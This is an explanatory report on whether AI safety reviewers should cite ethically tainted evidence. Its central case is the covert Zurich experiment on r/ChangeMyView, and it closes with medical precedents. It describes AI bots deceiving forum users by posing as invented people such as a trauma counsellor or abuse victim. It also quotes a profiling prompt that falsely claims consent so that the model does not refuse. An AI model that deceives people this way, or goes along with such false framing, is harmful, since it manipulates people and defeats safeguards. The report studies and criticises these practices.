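# Ethically tainted evidence in AI safety: whether and how to cite harmful or non-consented studies

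## What makes evidence ethically tainted?

Ethically tainted evidence is evidence obtained by wronging a person or an organisation, for instance by experimenting on people without their consent or by breaking into a computer to copy private records. The term comes from medicine. The American Medical Association writes of "ethically tainted data" in its code of ethics, and has in mind the Nazi experiments of the Second World War and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left men with syphilis untreated to see how the disease progressed.

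In AI safety, the problem comes up when someone reviewing existing evidence finds a study that bears directly on her question, then learns that the researchers never told their subjects about it, or that a test damaged a stranger's computers. She can leave the finding out, which gives her readers a poorer picture of the risk, or use it and build on the wrong done to those people. She can also compromise, for example by describing the study without relying on its numbers.

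Leaving out a study loses more when other evidence is scarce, and a reviewer who wants to know how an AI system affects people may have only one study to use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review written for governments, found that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are remain limited for most risks. Evidence from people is especially scarce. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They describe research with human subjects as rare in the field, far outnumbered by work with fixed sets of test questions and with language models that stand in for people. Respondents mostly thought such research valuable but lacked the time, money and access to participants to do it.

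### Some terms

Informed consent is agreement to take part in a study, given freely by someone who knows what the study involves. For example, a student gives informed consent if she signs a consent form after reading that she will spend four hours answering biology questions with a chatbot and may leave at any time.

An ethics committee approves or refuses research on people. For example, it might send back a plan to interview teenagers about chatbots because the plan doesn't include getting their parents' permission. In the United States, the committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with people, lets an IRB approve a study, demand changes or turn it down (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). The board must have at least five members, including someone from outside the institution and someone whose main concerns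 are not scientific.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a red-teamer might spend a week trying to talk a chatbot into encouraging self-harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system is able to do something gravely harmful. Testers might instruct an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to break into a practice network.

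An uplift study measures how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it. For example, half of a group of novices might plan a hazardous laboratory procedure with a chatbot and a search engine, and the other half with only the search engine. Experts would mark both sets of plans. Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) records that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties it to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next. Two "uplift" figures may therefore measure different things, in which case their average has no clear meaning.

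That matters most in a systematic review, which searches for every study on a question by a stated method and selects from the results by rules fixed beforehand. For example, a review might collect all randomised trials of AI persuasion since 2023 and compute their average effect. Fixed rules make it harder to quietly drop an awkward study, so reviewers need to decide how to handle tainted ones before they start.

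### Wrong, danger and unreliability

A reviewer may hesitate over a study because someone was wronged during the research, because its findings could help someone do harm, or because its findings may be false. A study can raise any one of these concerns without the others, though people often confuse them.

Sometimes the only problem with evidence is how it was obtained. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, discusses Crisis Text Line, a free American service for people in crisis. A for-profit company used the service's conversations, with identifying details removed. Users had been given a link to terms explaining how the service might share their data, but public reaction still ended the arrangement. Suppose a researcher had used the same conversations to test whether a language model can recognise suicidal intent. The conversations are genuine, the sample could be large, and the result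 would not be useful as a weapon, so any defect would lie in how the researcher obtained the text.

A defender could cite the link and the missing names to argue that there is no defect at all. This argument has some legal support, since the Common Rule exempts secondary research on private information if the investigator records it so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, does not contact them and does not try to re-identify them. But a person who texts a helpline and never opens the link does not know what will happen to her words, and so has not given informed consent in the sense above. Wilson points out more generally that an experiment can comply with the requirements and still violate ethical norms, so compliance is evidence, but not proof, that a study wronged nobody.

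Evidence can be dangerous to publish even when participants consented and an ethics committee approved the study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a randomised trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 527 volunteer red teams and 67 subject-matter experts. Uplift stayed below the study's threshold overall, but went slightly above it for radiological weapons and gave least concern for biological ones. A review can report these fairly reassuring results without helping an attacker. Publishing the teams' answers with the experts' marks, however, would show a would-be attacker which ideas specialists rate highest. Under the Common Rule, an IRB should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks of the research, so a committee that follows the rule can approve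 a study whose results nobody should print in full.

As for unreliability, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small uplift study in which participants did a harmless task, re-running the computations behind 20 published papers, with and without an AI agent's help. The study found a statistically significant benefit, but all five participants were coauthors of the paper. They knew when they had the agent's help, and they may have wanted it to do well. The study wronged nobody and its finding isn't hazardous, but it is weak evidence about researchers in general. Much red-teaming has a different weakness. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search, so they may show that a chatbot produced something harmful without showing whether the chatbot made any difference.

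The remedies differ, and they can conflict. If the researchers wronged people, the reviewer has to tell readers how the data were obtained and justify using them. A larger sample doesn't help, and may only mean that the researchers wronged more people. If the information is dangerous, she reports the conclusion and withholds the detail. If the study is unreliable, she wants every detail published, gives the study less weight, and runs a sensitivity analysis, repeating her calculation without the study to see whether the conclusion changes. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* published detailed logs of the participants' sessions, which is good practice for a weak study of a harmless task but would be reckless for a weapons trial.

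Unethical studies are sometimes also bad science. The AMA describes the worst medical experiments as both unethical and "of questionable scientific value". Higgins, Ballantyne and Lipworth (2020), in *Responding to unethical research*, observe that an argument for using such data depends heavily on the assumption that they are valid and valuable. If that assumption fails, the reviewer has nothing to weigh against the wrong and can stop there. Reviewers may be too quick to call a study bad science, because doing so avoids the moral argument. But bad conduct does not always make bad data. Participants who have consented to a study can hardly be kept from knowing whether they have an AI system's help, and people who know what a study is about may behave as they think the researchers would like. Secrecy removes some of that distortion. It wrongs the subjects but may make the result more informative,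 so a reviewer has to judge the quality of a study separately from its conduct.

### Kinds and grades of wrong

The wrongs that matter for AI evidence fall under five heads, and each covers a wide range. The cases in the table are invented.

| Wrong | A milder case | A graver case |
|---|---|---|
| No consent | A researcher counts words in public posts after removing the names | A researcher analyses therapy transcripts that patients believed were private |
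| Deception | Volunteers agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them about the purpose | Researchers pass off a chatbot as a human friend to people who do not know that a study exists |
| Harm to participants or testers | A red-teamer reads a few upsetting outputs and is free to stop | A red-teamer reads violent material for months without support and falls ill |
| Harm to outsiders | An agent under test slows a stranger's website for a minute | An agent under test gets into a hospital's network and halts its work |
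| Unlawful access | A researcher logs in with a leaked password, looks at nothing and logs out | A researcher copies thousands of private chats and keeps them |

The Common Rule gives a standard for part of this range. It defines "minimal risk" as harm or discomfort no greater, in likelihood or size, than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. A brief, harmless experiment on adults can also stay exempt from the regulation even if it misleads them, provided that they agreed in advance to take part and knew that the researchers might mislead them. Deceiving people who never agreed to anything is much more serious than deception of this sort, which is barely a wrong.

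Ethics committees offer less protection to the other people in the table. The approval criteria in the Common Rule concern risks to "subjects", living people about whom an investigator gathers information. The owner of a website that a runaway test takes down is not a subject, and the rule addresses outsiders mainly through the duty to report unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects "or others". Testers are also easy to overlook. Bo and colleagues observe that red-teaming involves human participants but treats them as parts of the evaluation pipeline, and an organisation that sees its red-teamers this way may never ask how the work affects them. The regulation also covers only research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a company that tests its own model with its own money may never submit the work to an IRB. A missing approval is therefore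 a reason to examine a study more closely, but proves little by itself.

Tainted evidence varies in whether the wrong behind it is still going on, as well as in how severe that wrong is. Rogers, Ballantyne and colleagues, in *Professor Wendy Rogers on unethical organ harvesting*, mention biometric data collected from Uyghurs who live under political surveillance in China. While the surveillance continues, treating the resulting papers with respect could help sustain it, and the people in the data are in no position to object. Once a wrong is over, a reviewer can no longer prolong it but may still insult the people who were wronged. Some wrongs, such as leaks of private messages, fall in between. The break-in may have taken an hour, but the messages stay exposed as long as copies circulate.

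Intention also matters, mostly for blame. Researchers who plan a covert experiment wrong people deliberately, while those whose agent escapes a badly configured test do not, though they may still be at fault for being careless with other people's computers. A hospital whose network goes down suffers much the same harm either way. A reviewer should therefore record intention and damage separately, and not rate the damage as smaller because the motive was innocent.

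*When Research Serves Good Purposes*, an essay on ill-gotten research, argues that whether such data may be used depends mainly on the nature of the unethical collection and on the potential benefits. That seems right, and it is a reason to grade wrongs by severity, since a blanket rule would fit AI evidence badly. The AMA holds that data from cruel and inhumane experiments should "virtually never be published", but that standard was made for atrocities. Applied to a survey with a defective consent form, it would exclude a great deal of evidence and protect hardly anyone. The danger of grading is that reviewers who want to use a finding will judge the wrong behind it to be minor. They can partly guard against this by recording the grade and their reasons before they consider how useful the result is.

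### From mentioning a study to republishing its data

"Using" a tainted study can mean at least five things. A reviewer could mention the imagined study of crisis conversations, telling readers that it exists and how the researcher got the data. She could cite its result, for example that the model recognised suicidal intent in most cases. She could average its result with those of other studies in a synthesis. She could reanalyse the data, which means obtaining the conversations and reading them again. Or she could republish the conversations for others to use.

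The AMA sets a single standard for whether one may "use or publish" findings from unethical experiments. Higgins, Rogers, Ballantyne and Lipworth (2020) distinguish three effects in *Against the use and publication of contemporary unethical research*, a paper on Chinese transplant research. They argue that a journal implicitly condones an unethical paper by failing to retract it, that citations reward the researchers, and that keeping the data in circulation makes it easier for other researchers, policymakers and clinicians to use them. A reviewer may cause one of these harms without the others. If she mentions the crisis study only to criticise it, she doesn't condone it, although a formal reference still adds to the researcher's citation count. Including the study's number in an average may give the researcher little credit, but it makes the taint hard to see, because someone who later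 quotes the average will probably never learn what went into it.

Reanalysis differs from all of these because it involves the people in the data again. Under the Common Rule, an investigator who obtains or analyses identifiable private information about a living person is doing research on a human subject, even if somebody else collected the information, but someone who only quotes a published percentage is not. A reviewer who may freely cite the crisis study could therefore need an ethics committee's approval before opening its files, if they could still identify the people who wrote. *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*, an interview published by the ETH Board, which governs Switzerland's federal institutes of technology, sets similar conditions for using stolen data. A project must not put anyone in the data at greater risk than the hack already did, and an ethics committee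 should have to approve it.

Republishing goes further, since the reviewer loses control over who reads the conversations and why. Because the Common Rule exempts secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available, one person who posts a file may also allow many others to study it without asking for consent.

The five acts can't be ranked so that permission for one covers all the lesser ones. A secure laboratory could reanalyse the answers from the weapons trial and add almost nothing to the danger, while one published sentence naming the most promising plan could add a good deal. The wishes of the people in the data may not follow such a ranking either. Someone who texted the helpline might welcome a reanalysis that checked whether the service had failed her, but object to seeing the original result cited in favour of a company's product.

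## What was done in the secret Reddit persuasion experiment, and what became of its results?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI systems to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum, without telling its users or moderators. None of the people they tested had agreed to take part. The researchers wanted to know how well large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can persuade people who think they are talking to a human. The question is important for assessing the risk of AI propaganda, and they believed that nobody had run a large experiment on it in a natural setting. After a public outcry they decided not to publish their results, but the results have continued to circulate.

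### How the experiment worked

On r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, she awards it a "delta". The researchers therefore had a steady supply of people with stated opinions and a public record of whether they changed their minds.

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View*, an unsigned 2025 abstract. Their software screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 to answer, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models writing the reply saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community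 aligned" condition, a version of GPT-4o wrote the replies after the researchers had fine-tuned it on comments that had earned deltas.

In every condition, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model chose one by comparing them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

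In many replies, the AI wrote as an invented person. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists comments in which it posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces a long first-person account in which an invented man describes being abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. The researchers say they reviewed every comment, which would mean that one of them read this account and approved it.

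The researchers also misled the model that profiled users. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* prints the prompt, which states that the users have given informed consent and donated their data, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". Presumably the researchers wrote this to keep the model from refusing.

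### What the researchers found

The bots commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted and analysed the remaining 478. They compared the bots' replies with direct replies by human users of the forum.

| Who wrote the reply | What the writer had to go on | Share of replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | The post | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
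| Personalised AI | The post and guesses about the poster | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Community-aligned AI | The post, after training on successful replies | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Human users | Whatever they knew | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

All three kinds of bot had success rates three to six times the human average. The personalised bots had a higher success rate than about 99% of the individual users in the comparison. Losing more than half the posts weakens the comparison with humans, but the gap is large.

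The difference between the generic and the personalised bots is tiny by comparison, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that guessing people's ethnicity and politics, one of the most intrusive things the researchers did, made the replies more persuasive.

The abstract also omits account bans that a reviewer would want to know about. The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might be behind the comments, and warned that networks of such bots could blend into online communities. But according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), they later explained on Reddit that 21 of their 34 original accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks, so other users could no longer see those accounts' posts. The bans may have had nothing to do with AI, since websites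 restrict new accounts for many reasons. Even so, a reader of the abstract alone would think that the bots had gone entirely unnoticed.

### What the ethics committee had approved

The researchers stated in the abstract that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, and they gave the moderators an approval number, but the committee's role was more limited than this suggests. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a researcher then at the university presented four studies to the committee in April 2024, of which only this one involved bots. The committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers could legally ignore this advice. They broke the forum's rule against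 undisclosed AI and told participants nothing while the experiment was running.

The researchers also changed the study. The moderators report that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. The researchers pointed to a provision that lets a group of studies go to the committee before every detail is settled. The university says that the lead researcher left in September, before the experiment began, and that nobody at the university was working on it at the time. This seems inconsistent with the formal warning that the principal investigator later received in response to a complaint to the university. The claimed approval is therefore weak evidence that anyone had properly reviewed the study.

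### The case for secrecy

The researchers had a serious reason for keeping the experiment secret. People who know someone is trying to persuade them may put up their guard, and people paid to take part in a study may not care much about the topic. A propagandist who used AI would not announce it, so an experiment with consent can't fully reproduce the situation that worried the researchers. They added that users of this forum ask to hear arguments against their views, and that ten to fifteen bot comments a day were negligible in a forum that gets about 7,000. Even Logan MacGregor, a moderator who told The Washington Post that the experiment had left him feeling violated, thought the researchers meant well and were right about the challenge AI presents.

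Ethics committees sometimes waive consent for reasons like these. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says she would have checked that the risk was no greater than in daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge was worth the waiver. Researchers must also tell participants what happened as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, much as researchers ask a school before doing research there.

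The need for secrecy could justify only part of this list. It may have prevented the researchers from asking each poster beforehand, but it doesn't explain why they hid the study from the moderators, who could have kept it secret from users. The moderators say they would have refused, which is a good reason to think their permission mattered. Secrecy during a study also doesn't excuse researchers from letting participants withdraw at the end. The researchers later disclosed the experiment to the moderators, who then told the users.

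Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk, though she admitted that she might not have foreseen it if she had been on the committee. The researchers can't make that excuse if they read each comment before it was posted. They also claimed in a Reddit comment, quoted in a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database, that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". But The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes a bot that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. This makes it hard to take the researchers' word for how carefully they screened the comments, even though a forum for arguing against people's opinions will attract some ugly arguments.

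The deception is towards the graver end of the scale of wrongs set out earlier, because the posters didn't know that a study existed. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes a statement that the researchers also wronged the marginalised groups whose members the bots impersonated and the forum itself, which depends on its users' trust. The harm on record is mainly distress and lost trust, and the university described the risks as minimal, but a study can treat people as mere research material without doing them much lasting damage.

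### Complaint, warning and withdrawal

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked for an apology and a review of how the study had been approved. They also asked the university to do what it could to prevent publication, arguing that publication would encourage other researchers to intrude on online communities.

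The chair of the ethics committee replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would review such studies more strictly. But the committee had no legal power to stop publication, and the university thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because it considered the findings important and the risk low.

The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced that the company was preparing formal legal demands. By 30 April the university, which had just defended publication, was telling journalists that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. The timing suggests that the publicity and the threat of legal action influenced them more than the complaint had, though they may also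 have changed their minds. The researchers later issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology".

The university also opened an internal investigation but does not appear to have publicized the outcome. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal inquiry, partly because she didn't yet know whether to investigate the university or the individual researchers.

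The university's promise of stricter review is easier to check, because the same ethics committee issued guidance for applicants in September 2025, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025). Researchers may still submit a group of studies before settling the details, and the registration can last up to four years. They must return to the committee only if a change to the plan changes an answer on its checklist from "no" to "yes", and they are responsible for noticing this. The guidance doesn't mention online communities or their moderators, although the committee had said it would coordinate with them. The committee may still do so in practice.

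The guidance on covert research requires researchers who deceive participants to explain the deception as soon as they finish collecting data. If they collected the data covertly, they must also get each participant's written consent before using it. It's unclear whether this consent rule was already in force when the committee saw the Reddit study. Under it, the researchers would probably have needed written permission from each of the 478 posters before counting any deltas.

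### How the unpublished results circulate

The decision not to publish came too late to keep the findings private. The moderators had already linked to the researchers' draft in their post. When public access to the draft ended, Retraction Watch, a site that reports on retracted and disputed research, replaced the link with a copy it had downloaded, as it noted in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Anyone can still read the results, though no journal has reviewed them.

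Writers differ in how they cite the experiment and what they report about it. Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed, two communication researchers in Singapore, studied the bots' comments in *How Far Did They Go*, a paper accepted for a 2026 workshop on language technology and politics. They list the experiment's abstract under "Anonymous", note that it circulated through Retraction Watch, and also cite the moderators' post and two news reports. The Decoder gives the success rates and reports that the study will remain unpublished, but omits the confidence intervals and the discarded posts. Horizons introduces its interview with the finding that the AI was three to six times more successful than humans, but doesn't mention that the researchers had decided not to publish the study.

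A reviewer has the same choices, and citing the abstract seems better than citing only the press. Her readers can then see how uncertain the estimates are and how much data the researchers threw out. They can't judge the headline number from a news report that leaves those details out, though citing one may look more discreet. The researchers have also stayed anonymous, so a citation adds nothing to their reputations, which removes one of the usual objections to citing tainted work. If she leaves the experiment out without comment, readers who have seen the 18% figure elsewhere won't know whether she rejected it or missed it.

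### How many comments were there?

Sources disagree about the size of the experiment. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments, a University of Lausanne page on research methods lists nearly 1,800 in more than 1,000 threads, and the moderators estimated about 1,700. These figures probably all refer to the total number of comments the bots posted. Ten to fifteen comments a day over four months would come to between 1,200 and 1,800, which is consistent with all three figures.

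Jaidka and Ahmed's archive is smaller, with 1,532 comments. Some comments were probably lost before anyone could save them. Reddit had removed some of the accounts before the moderators went public, and *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Administrata's repost of 404 Media's reporting, reports that hundreds of comments disappeared overnight.

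It is harder to explain why the archive covers 1,515 threads in five of Reddit's forums while the abstract describes 1,061 posts in one. The researchers wrote the abstract before the experiment ended, but at their usual pace the last few weeks would have added two or three hundred posts at most. They may have tried the bots elsewhere first, or left some threads out of their count without saying why.

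These differences also affect the result. The bots earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a success rate of about 8%, which is less than half the 17% and 18% in the abstract. Both sets of figures could be correct, because the lower rate includes replies to posts that were later deleted, and perhaps comments from shadow-banned accounts, which hardly anyone could have read. A review that quotes the 18% should state which comments were counted.

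### The 2026 reanalysis

To study how the bots had argued, Jaidka and Ahmed had another language model, Llama 3.3, label each comment for claims about identity, appeals to authority, and signs of faulty reasoning. Two people checked 400 of the faulty-reasoning labels and mostly agreed with the model and with each other. Jaidka and Ahmed checked the identity labels less thoroughly, looking through 100 cases and finding no systematic errors.

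The bots claimed an identity, such as survivor, veteran or member of a profession, in 43% of comments. They disagreed with or corrected the poster in 93%, cited outside sources in 75%, and appealed to personal experience in 65%. Earlier studies had found that most human counterarguments on the forum contain no appeal to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed compared the bots' comments with the findings of those studies rather than with human replies in the same threads, so differences in topic may explain some of the contrast.

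Two of their findings look weaker on inspection. They report that the bots referred to the identity of the person they were answering in 46% of comments, but their examples include comments that merely mention teenagers or American tourists, which is very different from targeting someone for being one. They also single out confirmation bias as especially common, but at 24% it ranks fifth of the eight kinds of faulty reasoning they counted. The public archive doesn't record which comments came from the personalised condition, so the reanalysis can't show how the profiling affected the text.

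The figure for invented identities is the most useful for judging the experiment itself. The reanalysis suggests that the bots routinely invented identities, which the handful of shocking examples published by the moderators could not establish. Many of the 657 comments with a claimed identity, such as one in which a bot said it worked in tech, were probably milder than those examples, but a bot that says this to win an argument still deceives the reader.

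Jaidka and Ahmed state that their work is exempt from ethics committee review because the posts are public and non-human and include no personally identifiable information. The last claim is doubtful. A machine wrote the comments, but it wrote them to particular people, sometimes after reading their posting histories, and some replies quote the poster's words. Jaidka and Ahmed also instructed their model to look for references to the other person's race, religion and trauma history, which would make little sense if the comments could contain nothing about a human being. A reader who finds the original thread may also find the poster's username and, through it, her other posts.

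Their better argument is that the material was already public. That would matter a lot under the American rules described earlier, and many researchers who use Reddit posts never consult an ethics committee. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media* cites a 2021 survey in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. The same article describes researchers who retracted a paper after it distressed the online community they had studied, even though they reported having ethical approval.

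The users of r/ChangeMyView had more reason than most to complain. The moderators left the bots' comments up so that users could see what had been done to them, but said they might delete the comments later. They had also asked the researchers not to publish the results. That request didn't bind Jaidka and Ahmed, and studying the comments isn't the same as publishing the experiment. But they have put their labelled dataset online, where it will remain even if the moderators delete the comments, and they don't report asking the moderators or the posters. In their ethics statement, they recommend that future guidelines include consultation with communities.

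They justify the reanalysis by arguing that ignoring such episodes doesn't reduce the risk, and that good rules need evidence of how persuasive AI behaves in practice. This argument is not very convincing for general claims about how AI argues, because their findings are all about what the bots wrote, not how people responded. Someone could have learned much of the same without using tainted evidence, by having the same models reply to old posts and posting none of the replies.

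The justification is stronger if the aim is to find out what the Zurich researchers did, because only the actual comments can show how often the bots lied about who they were. The forum's users also have an interest in the answer, which might have been a good reason to ask them.

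## What has medicine done with the results of unethical experiments?

Since the 1940s, doctors have argued about whether to use results far more tainted than those of the Reddit experiment. Many researchers used them without saying where they came from, and others refused to. Medical bodies eventually wrote rules for authors and editors who face this decision. Much of the argument has been about experiments at the Dachau concentration camp, where German doctors froze prisoners in tanks of ice water.

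### The Dachau hypothermia experiments

In 1942 the German air force was losing pilots who came down in the North Sea. Some died in the water, and others died for unknown reasons after a ship had picked them up. The air force wanted to know how long a man could survive in cold water and how best to warm him afterwards. In *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, the physiologist Robert Pozos describes how three doctors, Holzloehner, Finke and Rascher, investigated this by putting prisoners, some naked and some in flying gear, into water between about 2°C and 12°C. They recorded the men's temperature, heartbeat and blood chemistry as the men cooled, then tried to warm them with hot baths, heated sleeping bags, massage or blankets. Rascher also forced women to lie naked against the freezing men.

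Nobody knows how many people died. Leo Alexander, an American army doctor who investigated after the war, reported 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths. Rascher's assistant claimed that the doctors had used 280 to 300 prisoners and that 80 to 90 of them had died. The records survived because Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had them buried in a cave, where American troops found them.

The doctors reported that prisoners died when their core temperature fell to about 25°C. They also found that the core keeps cooling for a while after a person leaves the water, which explained the deaths on board ship. A hot bath, they found, was the best way to reverse the cooling.

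The hot bath, the finding most often credited with saving lives, wasn't new. A Russian scientist had reported in 1894 that rapid rewarming worked in animals. Georg Weltz, who led the air force's research in Munich, found the same in guinea pigs, and according to Pozos German doctors had adopted the treatment by 1942. Pozos also thinks the Dachau doctors could have learned most of the rest by cooling air force volunteers by two or three degrees, without risking their lives. They could not have learned how the human body behaves when it is close to death from cold without killing people.

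### Who wanted to use the results

American scientists began using the results of the Nazi cooling experiments as soon as the war ended. They compared the prisoners' cooling curves with records of American pilots rescued from cold water, and surgeons who were learning to cool patients during heart operations also cited the experiments. In *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan (2021) found that armed forces in many countries had also used the results. He describes the information as "silently becoming a part" of medical knowledge, so that people who rely on it no longer see how the Nazi doctors got it.

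Two later researchers used or wanted to use the results openly. One was John Hayward, a biologist in Canada who tested survival suits for people on fishing boats. Cohen explains in *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments* that Hayward used the Dachau cooling curve to estimate how long a suit would protect someone at nearly fatal temperatures. Rescuers could use that estimate to judge whether a missing boater might still be alive. Hayward disliked relying on the curve but said there would be no other "in an ethical world".

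The other was Pozos himself. He ran a hypothermia laboratory in Duluth, Minnesota, and would not let his volunteers' temperature fall below 36°C, so he could only guess what happened to people much colder than that. He planned to publish Alexander's report with his own commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but its editor, Arnold Relman, refused.

Hayward's explanation comes from a 1984 survey by Kristine Moe, a journalist who asked people in medical publishing, Holocaust studies and ethics whether scientists should cite Nazi data. Some wanted journals to exclude all unethical research, some wanted no policy at all, and others would publish selected results or publish them with a disclaimer. Moe concluded that scientists should use the data only if they were clearly valid and the information was unavailable elsewhere, and that anyone who used them should acknowledge the horror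 behind them.

### Were the results any good?

Moe's first condition turned out to be the hardest to settle. The physician Robert Berger reviewed the experiments in *Nazi Science* (1990) and found critical shortcomings in their content and credibility. In *Ethics in scientific communication* (1994), he called the data worthless and complained that scientists had endorsed the results for almost fifty years without examining them, probably often by copying citations from one another. He also objected to colleagues who accepted that the project as a whole was flawed but still defended parts of it.

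Pozos replies that Berger puts too much weight on Rascher, who was poorly trained and may have falsified data on another project. Holzloehner and Finke were competent physiologists, and the German air force needed correct answers. He adds that the small numbers and lack of statistics were normal in 1942. His best evidence is that later researchers confirmed some of the findings in ethical studies. They found, as Rascher had, that another person's body heat is a poor way to warm someone with hypothermia, and that moderate drinking doesn't change how fast people cool. The non-fatal part of the cooling curves also matched the records of the rescued American pilots.

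These checks make it hard to believe that the data were worthless throughout, but they don't help much with the part that Hayward and Pozos wanted. That part covers temperatures near death, where nothing could replace the data and nobody can ethically check them. Researchers can confirm findings only at temperatures that volunteers can safely reach, where they no longer need the Dachau data. Hayward trusted the curve because its shape near death looked consistent with its shape at warmer temperatures, which is some reassurance. But the prisoners were starving and had little fat to keep them warm, so the curve may be a poor guide to how a healthy sailor would cool. The record also leaves the number of dead uncertain by a factor of six, which is another reason to doubt the data.

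The Americans who first evaluated the results later changed their assessments. Alexander had recommended that American rescue services adopt the rewarming treatment immediately, but according to NOVA, the American television science series, he later concluded that the results were undependable. Andrew Ivy, who assessed the results for the Nuremberg trials, wrote that the Nazi experiments had added nothing significant to medicine, then told a colleague in 1954 that some of the results were very worthwhile.

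Berger's review was also controversial because, to explain what was wrong with the data, he had to print a good deal of them, in the journal that had turned Pozos down. A letter to the editor, *Nazi science* (1991), called this offensive and unwarranted. The objection seems too strong, since readers could not have judged Berger's criticism without seeing the data. But Post (1991), in *The echo of Nuremberg*, reports that many survivors were particularly offended to see the hypothermia data in print. Pozos mentions that a small number of Dachau survivors thought scientists could use the data.

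### The phosgene data

Manufacturers use phosgene, a poison gas from the First World War, to make plastics and pesticides. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was preparing a report on its dangers, and a consulting firm's draft drew on wartime experiments in which Nazi doctors had exposed prisoners to the gas. Time magazine put the number of prisoners at forty, while Cohen counts 52 and says that four died. The draft described the subjects only as "prisoners of war". Sholiton reports in *Scientists Debate The Use Of Tainted Data From The Nazis* that this phrase troubled some EPA scientists enough that they looked up the source.

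Twenty-two of the agency's staff protested in a letter to its administrator, Lee Thomas. Some argued that using the data "debases us all" and gives such experiments legitimacy. JTA's *EPA Decides to Bar Use of Nazi Data* cites an agency spokesman as saying that Thomas received the letter on a Monday and excluded the data the same day. Thomas also asked a committee of senior scientists to write a policy for future cases.

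The data also had scientific problems. The Nazi report didn't record the prisoners' sex or weight, or how the doctors had measured the fluid in their lungs. Todd Thorslund, whose firm had prepared the draft, answered that phosgene is so toxic that only the dose in the air matters. He also thought the prisoners' poor health made the data more useful, because the EPA wanted to protect people especially sensitive to the gas. That argument is reasonable for a cautious safety limit, but it would not justify using the data to estimate the risk to an average person.

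Thomas thought the agency could get similar information from animal experiments and from the medical records of workers exposed by accident. If he was right, the agency lost little by refusing to use the prisoners' data. But it's unclear whether the data would have changed the EPA's estimate, and Thomas, who decided within a day, is unlikely to have found out. To find out, the agency would have had to run the calculation with the data, at least privately, and the protesters might have opposed that too.

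Other scientists disagreed with the decision. Michael Zimmerman, a biologist, asked Sholiton whether research should start from scratch if the data could save a factory worker's life. Alan Nixon (1988) argued for using good data in *If The Data's Good, Use It*. On the other side, Hartmut Hanauske-Abel, a German doctor who had lost his job after writing about his profession's conduct under Hitler, wanted editors never to republish Nazi data in excerpts. He accepted printing the reports in full, because they would remind readers of the horror. His distinction is awkward for reviewers, who usually excerpt a number from a study without most of its history.

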